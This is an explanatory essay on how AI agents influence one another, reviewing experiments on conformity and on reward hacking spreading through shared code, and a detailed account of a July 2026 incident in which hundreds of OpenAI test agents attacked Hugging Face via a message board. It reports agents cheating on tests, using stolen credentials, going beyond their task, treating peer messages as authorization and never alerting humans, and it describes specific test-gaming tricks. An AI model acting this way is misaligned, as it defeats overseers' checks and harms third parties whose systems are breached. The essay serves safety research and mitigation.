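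*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 448 claims, each either true or false. The agents judged each claim, then read their neighbours' verdicts and judged again for up to ten rounds. A fixed formula combined the verdicts, giving an agent's own verdict a weight of α and each neighbour's a weight of 1 − α, and multiplying each verdict's weight by the confidence stated with it.

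The effect of α depends on how many neighbours an agent has. With α = 0.75 and equal confidence, an agent with two neighbours never gives way, even if both disagree, while an agent with six gives way when at least five disagree.

Accuracy was usually highest at α = 0.75 and tended to rise with the number of neighbours. At that setting, GPT-4o groups judged 79% of the claims correctly when each agent had two neighbours and 85% when each had six. The groups with six neighbours per agent also agreed sooner, in 3.4 rounds rather than 5.1. But standard errors could be as large as nine percentage points, so small differences may be due to chance. Denser networks and lower values of α also produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence. More contact can improve a group's average accuracy while making its remaining mistakes harder to notice.

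Han and colleagues also tested a star network, in which one central agent reads six reports and decides for the group. A central GPT-4o agent was right 69% of the time when the formula gave no weight to its own verdict, 82% at α = 0.75 and 77% when the formula gave no weight to the reports. In groups that mixed models, accuracy depended mainly on the central agent's model. A central GPT-3.5 agent reached 77% even when some of the reports came from GPT-4o, compared with 82% when the two models swapped places. The central agent also agreed more often with agents that ran on its own model. One strong agent that only sends reports may therefore do little to correct a weaker agent that makes the decision.

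### A social network of AI agents

Evidence from outside the laboratory is much harder to interpret. In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) studied Chirper.ai, a social network with about 75,000 agents that people create but that post and comment by themselves. They analysed about eight million English texts from the network and used an automated classifier to label the most toxic tenth.

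Toxic replies were more likely after toxic posts, although many followed harmless ones. The number of toxic posts an agent had commented on alone predicted, with about 87% accuracy, whether it would write more than a few toxic replies.

Contagion could explain this pattern, but so could how often an agent comments, because an agent that comments more has more chances both to meet a toxic post and to write a toxic reply. The probability of toxic replies also rose with the number of harmless posts an agent had answered, though less steeply. Some users had written personas that called for sexual or hateful content, and agents with those personas may have sought out toxic posts. A test of self-correction would need to measure whether agents recover after a period of harmless posts, which Coppolillo and colleagues leave open.

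### Which of these are information cascades?

A strict information cascade, like the one in the spreadsheet example, needs a question with a right answer, separate evidence for each agent, and earlier choices that rationally outweigh an agent's own evidence. No experiment in the table meets all three conditions.

| Experiment | Agents per group | Right answer? | Separate evidence? | Do choices feed back? |
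|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues, songs | 720 | No | Different tastes only | Yes |
| De Marzo and colleagues, arbitrary options | Up to 1,000 | No | No | Yes |
| De Marzo and colleagues, opinions | 50 | No | No | Yes |
| Ashery and colleagues, letters | 24 to 200 | No, but matching pays | Own past encounters | Yes |
| Baumann and Starnini, posts | 1,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Han and colleagues, fact-checking | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |

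*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes a task in which a model received a clue about an investment, correct 70% of the time, and then read the decisions of one to three equally accurate analysts. The model's own decision wasn't passed on to anyone else, so the task tests only one step of a cascade and can't show whether a group would recover from a shared mistake.

Some group results still resemble what cascade theory predicts. In the song experiment, early choices had lasting effects, parallel worlds reached different outcomes, and later agents' own judgments influenced the outcome less than they would have if the agents had chosen separately.

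The theory is less accurate about how firmly a group holds its position. In a strict cascade, an agent has no more reason to follow a long run of copied choices than a short one. In the experiments on opinions, agents followed a large majority more than a small one, so a nearly unanimous group was the hardest to move. This is closer to the naive herding that Eyster and Rabin described, in which people treat each copied choice as independent. But the prompts didn't say how the other agents had formed their opinions, so the models may have assumed those opinions were independent.

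A group that has counted every copy as fresh evidence would need much stronger evidence to correct a mistake than a group in a strict cascade. None of the group experiments in the table tested this by giving agents new evidence after they had settled on an answer.

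## Does seeing others break a rule make AI agents break it?

Many AI agents break a rule more often after seeing teammates break it, and in some experiments nearly all of them do. The size of the effect depends on the model and on what the agents see. Agents readily copy working code that an automated check has accepted, but messages urging an agent to break a rule can make it less willing to.

Much of the evidence concerns reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

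### A test that only forbidden code can pass

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent had to write a program and could run visible tests on it. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to change or bypass the tests, or write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases. An agent that couldn't complete the task was to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could therefore submit a correct program that failed or report the fault, but it could pass only by cheating, for instance with code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

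Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, automatically labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

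Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of exposure, because the cheats came from live teammates, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead the rest of its team to cheat as well. In later experiments, Vaid planted the cheats and so controlled which agents saw one, and the effect was still large.

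| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid also pooled ten comparisons between agents that saw an accepted cheat and agents that worked alone or had an empty record. Seeing the cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 119, enough to raise a rate of 7% to 90%.

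Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. It evidently understood the problem, so its honesty can't be explained by not seeing how the cheat worked.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show how a cheat spreads once it exists but give little evidence of how often one would appear in ordinary work. Also, unlike most real tasks, all the tasks were programming problems that no honest program could pass.

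### Method, permission or norm?

A cheat in a shared record could influence an agent in three ways. It shows the agent a working method it might not have thought of. If the cheat is labeled "accepted", the agent may take that as permission. The cheat also shows what teammates do, which may set a descriptive norm that the agent follows.

Vaid combines the permission and norm explanations, proposing that an accepted violation signals what the group tolerates. But the experiments varied the parts of the record separately, so the explanations can be compared. The table gives results for GPT-5.6-luna from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

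| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no sentence about acceptance | 6% |
| Empty record, with the sentence | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with neither labels nor the sentence | 64% |
| The cheat labelled "accepted", without the sentence | 81% |
| The cheat with the sentence but no labels | 88% |
| The cheat with both | 96% |
| The cheat accepted, then a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
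| The cheat after review by another AI agent, which rejected all but 1 of 172 | 34% |

Seeing a teammate's cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 6% to 64%, even when the record didn't indicate approval. Most of that increase must come either from agents learning how to cheat or from their treating cheating as the norm, and several results suggest the former. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, cheating rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work had been accepted didn't raise it further. The first cheat in a record also had a much larger effect than the second and third together, which fits learning a method better because one example is enough for that, while a norm should grow stronger as more teammates follow it. Adding a heading that presented the record as only information about what teammates had done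 reduced cheating by GPT-4.1 only from 86% to 80%.

The norm may still have some effect. Agents copied a cheat in 84 of 84 cases when it appeared as a teammate's work and in 72 of 84 when the same code appeared as their own earlier attempt. The snippet test is also hard to reconcile with the much higher rates in the table. The code itself may partly explain this difference, since agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in only 11.

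The evidence that permission leads agents to cheat is stronger. The sentence about acceptance led to a good deal of cheating even when agents had neither a method nor a bad example to follow. When the approval was withdrawn in the note about the audit but the method was left in place, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. There was also a penalty in that note, so agents may have cheated less partly to avoid it. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning.

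Vaid looked for the same thing inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a detector trained on the model's internal activity to recognise when a prompt permitted cheating. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence for the permission explanation.

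If agents treated the label as permission, they were wrong. The instructions still prohibited the cheat, and the label meant only that the code had passed the visible tests. A cheat would pass those tests whether or not the principal allowed cheating, so the label is no evidence of permission (its likelihood ratio is 1). The note about the audit was much better evidence of what the principal wanted, yet two thirds of the agents cheated after reading it.

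The label gives some information about the method, because it confirms that the code passes. But agents could run the tests themselves, and most also copied a cheat that was automatically labeled "rejected". Rejection by the AI reviewer seems to have deterred more of them, though 34% still copied the cheat, well above the 7% that cheated alone.

### New problems and large networks

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat tended to cheat again. In one experiment, agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the earlier conversation still being in view.

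Vaid also tested whether a single cheater could influence a large group, using 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The other 191 could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

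The planted cheater can't have started all the cheating. Its six neighbours made up only about 3% of the 191 agents, so most of those that cheated in the first round had not seen its code. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates' code fail the faulty test, though nobody had shown them a cheat. When the record was empty, no agents cheated in teams of 7, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. Some agents apparently cheated because they had seen that honest code wouldn't pass, which may also have influenced those that cheated in the first round.

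Cheating spread to slightly more agents when Vaid linked them at random (34%) than when an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another (26%), but the experiment was too small to establish a difference. The choice of problem mattered far more. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so agents don't always copy a persistent cheater.

### Warnings from honest agents

A single message from an honest agent could prevent much of the cheating. When the record had no labels and no sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents copied a teammate's cheat. Only 18 did when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. A message in which the cheater endorsed its own approach made almost no difference, with 53 of 84 agents cheating.

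In another experiment, agents saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. The first warning had about the same effect as the truthful partner in Asch's line experiment. In the large networks, warnings from the planted honest agents held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent.

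Warnings worked much less well when the record showed the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated when it was shown as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label. The warning's placement also mattered. Copying was almost unchanged when an honest agent's note explaining why it had aborted appeared in the record above its code; 78 of 84 agents copied with the note, compared with 81 without it.

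The warnings combined information about the fault, a reminder of the rule and an example of dissent, so it is unclear which of the three influenced the agents. Once a cheat has been accepted, the information may explain much of the effect. When the record included a note acknowledging that the test was faulty, but no teammate dissented, 81% of GPT-5.6-luna agents cheated, almost the same as the 82% after a warning. The note had a larger effect on GPT-4.1, whose cheating rate fell from 86% to 44%.

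Vaid recommends that systems label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. The order matters because a false sign of approval seems hard to correct once agents have read it.

### Do other models copy cheats?

A study by researchers at Meta and Duke University also found that cheating spreads through shared code, but ranks the models differently. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models on programming tasks with exploitable tests until the models learned to cheat. They then gave 14 other models examples of the cheating models' code, described as a team's solutions that had passed the automated grader. The examples came from other tasks, so to cheat, a model had to adapt the trick to its own task.

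When given ten examples of one trick, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, every OpenAI model copied cheats that had been accepted, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. They tested different versions of the models. Vaid's instructions also prohibited the cheat and offered a way to abort, while Hu and colleagues' prompt for the copying agents did neither. Hu and colleagues' result therefore shows that models pick up a trick from teammates' code, but not that they break an explicit rule to use it. GPT-5.5's low rate also depended on having only one attempt. When its first attempt had failed and it could read the test results and try again, it cheated about 15% of the time with three examples and 25% with ten.

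In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, the engineer Mawer (2026) got a result closer to Vaid's for Claude. Mawer planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the hack, but it never removed it either.

How often a model copies a cheat also depends on the form of the cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one trick, a configuration file that made the testing program report failures as passes, 85% of the time. It copied another, a command that ended the program before the tests could fail, only 19% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file looks like a normal part of a test setup, whereas the command looks unrelated to the task. Both kinds of example had passed the same grader, so the difference supports the method explanation.

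They also worked out when a cheat should spread through a chain of agents. Suppose a small share x of the passing solutions in circulation are cheats, and each new agent reads k solutions. The chance that it reads a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent copies the trick after reading one cheat, and u the probability that an agent that has read none solves the task honestly. The next agents then produce cheats at a rate of about kθx and honest solutions at a rate of about u, so the new share of cheats is roughly

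(kθ/u) × x

Cheats spread if kθ/u is greater than 1 and die out if it is less, where k is the number of solutions each agent reads, θ is the chance that it copies a single cheat, and u is how often agents solve the task honestly. For example, if agents read five solutions and copy a single cheat 10% of the time, cheats spread on tasks that agents honestly solve less than half the time. In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats over the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks some chains kept cheating after the original cheater had left. Agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more as the chain went on, and justified the trick more often and more persuasively in their code comments. Vaid's problems are the extreme case, because no honest program can pass and u is zero.

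When one agent combined the work of four coders, it almost never kept a program that cheated if an honest coder's program had also passed the tests. But a "passed" label could mislead reviewers as well as imitators. Most models that reviewed code for cheating let more cheating through when they could see that the code had passed.

### Reports of other people's luck

Agents may also hear what happened to someone who broke a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and recommend a toner supplier. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation, and suppliers with the relevant certificate charged nearly twice as much as those without it. Some requests ended with a line or two about another office of the company, and the models had no way to check these claims.

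In one version, that office had chosen an uncertified supplier and been fined $4,800. When the prompt described fines as small and unlikely, this news raised the share of Grok 4.1 Fast's recommendations that complied with the regulation from 8% to 92%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. In another version, the office had chosen an uncertified supplier, escaped an audit and saved about $2,400. This news lowered compliance, but the effect was smaller and was statistically significant in only two models, Nemotron 3 Super (a drop of 41 percentage points) and Grok 4.1 Fast (28).

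The first response is larger than the costs alone would justify. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so a $4,800 fine would make compliance the cheaper choice only if the chance of being fined were above 50%. One fine at another office is weak evidence that the chance was so high. The models may have taken the news as a sign that the company cared about the regulation, especially since the message said the legal department wanted people to keep the fine in mind.

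Other pressures mattered more than what the other office had got away with. When a user said the order was urgent, compliance with the regulation fell to 9% or less in all twelve models. In these tests, the regulation was stated as plain information and the fine was small. Rank may matter too. Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports that lower-status agents in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests.

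### Teammates who argue and teammates who change their minds

An experiment by the security company Check Point closely resembles the example of the financial summary. Laurmaa (2026), in *Peer pressure works on AI agents*, describes how researchers put an agent on a finance team and forbade it to open a folder that held a file it needed for a report. To comply, the agent had to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board of scripted updates from ten teammates.

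The researchers adjusted the scenario so that the agent would open the folder about half the time. The results therefore show which messages made a difference, but not how often agents would open forbidden folders in ordinary work. Each series of runs had its own baseline because the agent's behaviour varied.

In the first series, the agent opened the folder 33% of the time when nobody tried to persuade it. All three kinds of persuasion lowered that rate. It fell to 11% when teammates insisted that the ban had been lifted and that several of them had already read the file, and to 9% when they argued that three blocked tickets would do more harm than a brief look in the folder. It fell to 17% when a teammate that had helped the agent earlier asked for a favour in return. The agent answered one such argument by calling the rule "categorical". The messages may have made the agent suspicious,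 or may simply have reminded it of the ban.

Teammates who changed their minds had the opposite effect. They first posted that they would obey the ban, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to open it. One reversal raised the rate from 33% to 48%. In the main series, the rate was 44% with no reversals and 98% with eight.

The agent seems to have given each reversal nearly full weight. A rise from 33% to 48% multiplies the odds of opening the folder by about 1.9. If each of eight reversals had multiplied the odds by that much, the rate in the main series would have reached 99%, close to the 98% that Laurmaa reports. These are odds of acting rather than of believing, and two results from different series are weak evidence for a rule. But an agent that suspected its teammates of copying one another would have responded less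 strongly to eight reversals.

Across more than 400 violations, the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason. Anyone reading its logs would have missed the influence, which is obvious when the conditions are compared. Vaid's agents, by contrast, often wrote that earlier acceptance had persuaded them. An agent's explanation can therefore be useful when it mentions peers, but the absence of any mention is poor evidence that peers had no effect.

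Laurmaa's results come from one unnamed model on one task. The teammates followed scripts, so the experiment doesn't show whether live agents would make and then break such promises, or whether they would object when others did.

### Do claims and demonstrations work differently?

The agent in Check Point's experiment read messages from teammates who said they had opened the folder, but it never saw anyone open it. Those messages were no easier to verify than the insistent teammates' claim that several of them had already read the file. Violations rose after the messages in Check Point's experiment and fell to a third of the baseline after the insistent teammates' claim. Since both were unverifiable reports, the results don't show that agents copy what their teammates do but resist what they say.

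In the first report, the senders applied pressure and claimed that the ban had been lifted, which showed that they wanted something. In the second, they asked for nothing and went against what they had promised, which may have made the report seem more sincere. A sceptical reader has slightly more reason to trust the second kind of message, but only slightly, because an attacker can script a change of mind as easily as an argument.

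Vaid's experiments include real demonstrations, as code that an agent could read and run. These had a strong effect without any persuasion, and the cheater's endorsement did not add to that effect. But words that favoured caution sometimes had large effects too. Honest warnings prevented most of the cheating when the record had no labels, and news of a fine greatly changed how some purchasing assistants behaved.

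The evidence therefore better supports a distinction between urging an agent to break a rule and reporting that others have broken it than a distinction between what other agents say and what they do. Even so, the support comes mainly from one model in Check Point's experiment. A better test would show agents the same conduct by teammates, some in a message and others in a log entry, with and without a request to join in.

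## How agents reasoned about their peers in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after reading about it on a shared message board. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Nobody had scripted the messages, so the incident shows how agents responded to real peers. But there was no control group, so it is hard to separate the influence of peers from everything else the agents had in common.

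The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, from a program by using a specific security flaw, and was told that any other method would fail. Some tasks could not be solved using the assigned flaw. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

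The attack grew out of a joint effort by agents to fool the test's automated scorer. They hoped to learn more about the scorer from data held by Hugging Face. Early on July 11, one agent obtained private data from the company's servers. Another did the same and posted the result, and hundreds of agents then joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have done so only briefly. Most agents had found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so these rates don't apply to agents doing ordinary work.

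### How the investigators read the transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the research organisation METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' written reasoning. They could read only a small part themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and classify the rest. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that it made mistakes they didn't notice for some time. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

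The count of agents in the attack comes from a search of the full set, but the finding that agents knew they were out of bounds comes from only 10 to 30 transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contain commands that agents had falsified as small tests, though a search found no sign that agents had falsified their reasoning.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so many of the published quotations are paraphrases. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

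### Why agents joined

The investigators had an AI agent tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of July 11. It could tag several reasons for each agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
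| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records of earlier attempts were the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the tags carefully, so small differences between rows mean little.

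Most agents therefore seem to have joined because they thought the attack would help them pass the test. Between 25 and 46 of the 100 mentioned an assignment or helping peers, depending on how much the two groups overlap. This is hard to reconcile with the forum post *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, which argues that the vast majority of the agents "explicitly chose loyalty to other AI agents over humans".

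But the table probably understates the influence of peers. It lists what agents hoped to gain and has no row for agents reassured by seeing others take part. Before the attack, agents on the board had also organised a project to study the scorer, so a newcomer could adopt that goal from its peers and then describe it as its own. Agents can also respond to peers without mentioning them, as Check Point's experiment with the forbidden folder showed.

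According to Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), some agents also risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, and they did not free ride on others' work. Some of this help was self-interested, because a cheat that worked on every task would have benefited most agents on the board. But self-interest can't explain why some agents gave up their own runs to test an idea, because they would no longer be running when the others used the results.

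### "Peers doing it"

One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Whether the task was possible and what other agents were doing had no bearing on whether the attack was permitted.

The peers' conduct wasn't useful evidence that OpenAI had permitted the attack. Over 90% of the established agents joined it although their instructions ruled it out. Even if all of them would have joined with OpenAI's permission, seeing a typical peer take part would multiply the odds of permission by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The agent couldn't have known the 90% figure, but it could tell from the board that its peers were taking the same test.

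In the transcripts they checked, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged going beyond their task, but found none that decided the attack was part of it. These agents went ahead without permission and did not believe they had it, so there was no false belief for better evidence to correct.

In other cases, agents treated a peer's message as authorisation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that its instructions didn't cover this, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued, although the second agent had no authority to approve this.

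Agents also treated silence as permission. They used words such as HOLD and VETO on the board to avoid interfering with each other's work. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service reasoned that it was free to see what they gave access to, because the board had no rule against using them. Another announced a plan with higher stakes than usual, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and proceeded when none came. Few peers could have read the message in that time, so their silence gave almost no evidence that they agreed.

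### Refusals, a veto and no alarm

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. OpenAI quotes other refusals, including one from an agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." Neither account gives the total number of refusals. An agent that left without posting was invisible to the others, so support for the attack looked closer to unanimous on the board than it was, which is another example of selective reporting. At least one agent did post that it declined, but OpenAI doesn't report whether this changed any other agent's mind.

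More often, agents with doubts ruled out some actions but continued the attack. One had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to do so because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to.

Peers could also restrain an agent. One agent with access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first obeyed. The veto was no better authenticated than the "GO" message, but obeying it was much safer, since it only meant not sending an email the agent had no permission to send. The vetoing agent's ethical judgment was still odd, because it objected to a polite email to a stranger but advised getting the data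 through Hugging Face instead, in the middle of an attack on the company.

No agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the board, where one agent called for urgent containment after finding a private key in a log. This was mostly not a volunteer's dilemma, because almost none of the agents thought of telling a person.

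### A false belief about the scorer

Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Most didn't think this was enough, because they had read in a paper about ExploitGym that a flag counted only if the agent had obtained it through the intended flaw. They inferred that the scorer would read their transcripts to check. OpenAI says the published version of the test does check this, but the version it ran did not. The agents could have passed by submitting their flags, but they spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about that check.

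Hundreds of agents repeated this belief, but their only real evidence for it was the paper and the public code, so their agreement added little to what one careful reader would have known. Doubts could also disappear between messages. One post warned that a flag obtained by the shortcut "MAY FAIL", but when the agent that had started the board handed its work to a successor, it simply described the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning that the method used to get the flag mattered.

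The belief was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had finished. Several early signals were false alarms the agents had triggered themselves, and they posted corrections. The best result showed part of a command the scorer used, but not whether the scorer read transcripts.

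The mistake also gave agents a way to put pressure on each other. An agent that had seen its flag through the shortcut considered itself "poisoned", or certain to fail, so others could wrongly argue that it had nothing to lose by risking its run. One such agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to delay. A peer told it that the results would save hundreds of others and that it should "please honor commit". It appears to have given in, though the investigators couldn't confirm this. The appeal to its promise was normative pressure in Deutsch and Gerard's sense.

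### Mistakes that agents did correct

Agents did better with claims that several of them could test. Their virtual machines sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state, and one early theory was that the machines were short of memory. That theory lost support when other agents reported resets on machines that were using little memory. Another agent announced that resets followed a schedule and predicted the next one. The prediction failed, and others quickly pointed out the failure. The group still didn't become much more careful. A later agent also inferred a schedule, from the gap between two waves of resets, and persuaded others to rush their plans, but no reset came at the predicted time.

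Agents also tried out each other's technical discoveries, unlike the teams that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied. For example, one of the main coordinators thought it possible but unlikely that Hugging Face hosted the programs the agents were supposed to attack. It assigned agents to look for a connection and asked them to report negative results too. They found no connection, and the coordinator apparently lost interest in the attack.

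These examples fit the theory of cascades, in which new public evidence can overturn a shared mistake. Any agent whose machine had restarted could post a counterexample to a theory about resets, while nobody could post a score. But the examples are anecdotes that an AI model helped select, so they don't show how often the group corrected itself.

Checking who had sent a message was harder than checking a technical claim, because anyone could post under any name. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. At least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

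### Peer influence or common causes?

The agents might have behaved alike because most of them ran on the same model and faced the same problem. About 95% ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI says in its technical report it had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. Copies of a model may well choose the same way around an obstacle even if they have no message board to communicate through.

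Impossible tasks were clearly part of the cause, and the software developer Willison calls them the "instigating factor". OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one they had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board, perhaps because they had more time to find it. Hugging Face was an obvious target even without a campaign against it. In May, an agent that needed a missing file for an unrelated training task had already searched the site using somebody else's exposed credentials.

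Missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do. The agents also lacked the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding those instructions and software cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. That result doesn't show how the same agents would have responded to hundreds of peers urging them on.

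The timing is the best evidence that peers made a difference. Early on July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. After one of them showed that it could read private data, the share rose to over 90% within hours. The tasks, the training and the missing safeguards were the same before and after, so they can't explain the change by themselves. But agents could now read about a method that worked and see more and more peers using it. The rise fits the finding from controlled experiments that one working example can be enough to spread a violation, though the incident doesn't show how much of the rise came from the method and how much from the growing number of peers taking part.

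Training and peer influence are also compatible explanations, because training may have taught the agents to look for peers and rely on them. During part of the internal model's training, agents had an earlier unauthorised message board and internet access. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. Running the same agents on the same tasks without a board would help to measure how much the peers added, but the outside investigators couldn't try this because they had no access to the internal model.

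### OpenAI's explanation and its changes to training

OpenAI lists four patterns behind the incident: cheating to obtain rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Its technical report calls the combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents "rare and unexpected". In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that the causes produced one another, so their combination was not a coincidence. The sequence of events supports him, since persistent agents with impossible tasks looked for help, found each other, and then had more ways to persist.

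OpenAI's changes to training address several of these links. It is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising that a task is impossible or broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, fewer agents will look for a message board. The graders will need to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, or models may learn to give up too early.

OpenAI is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions in messages between agents. It also plans to make models robust to manipulation over "non-verified channels", and to train them to stay within their task and permissions even when they encounter exposed credentials or "persuasive peers". In August 2026 it described much of this as work in progress and gave no results showing how well it protects against peer influence. Mowshowitz considers the work necessary but doubts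 it is sufficient, because it targets the particular symptoms that appeared in July.

Distrusting unauthorised instructions should help agents with a message like "GO". It would help less with the agent that continued because its peers were "doing it", since nobody had instructed that agent. Training models to keep to their permissions whatever their peers do addresses that case more directly, and still lets them use what peers know, such as the counterexamples that disproved the theories about resets.
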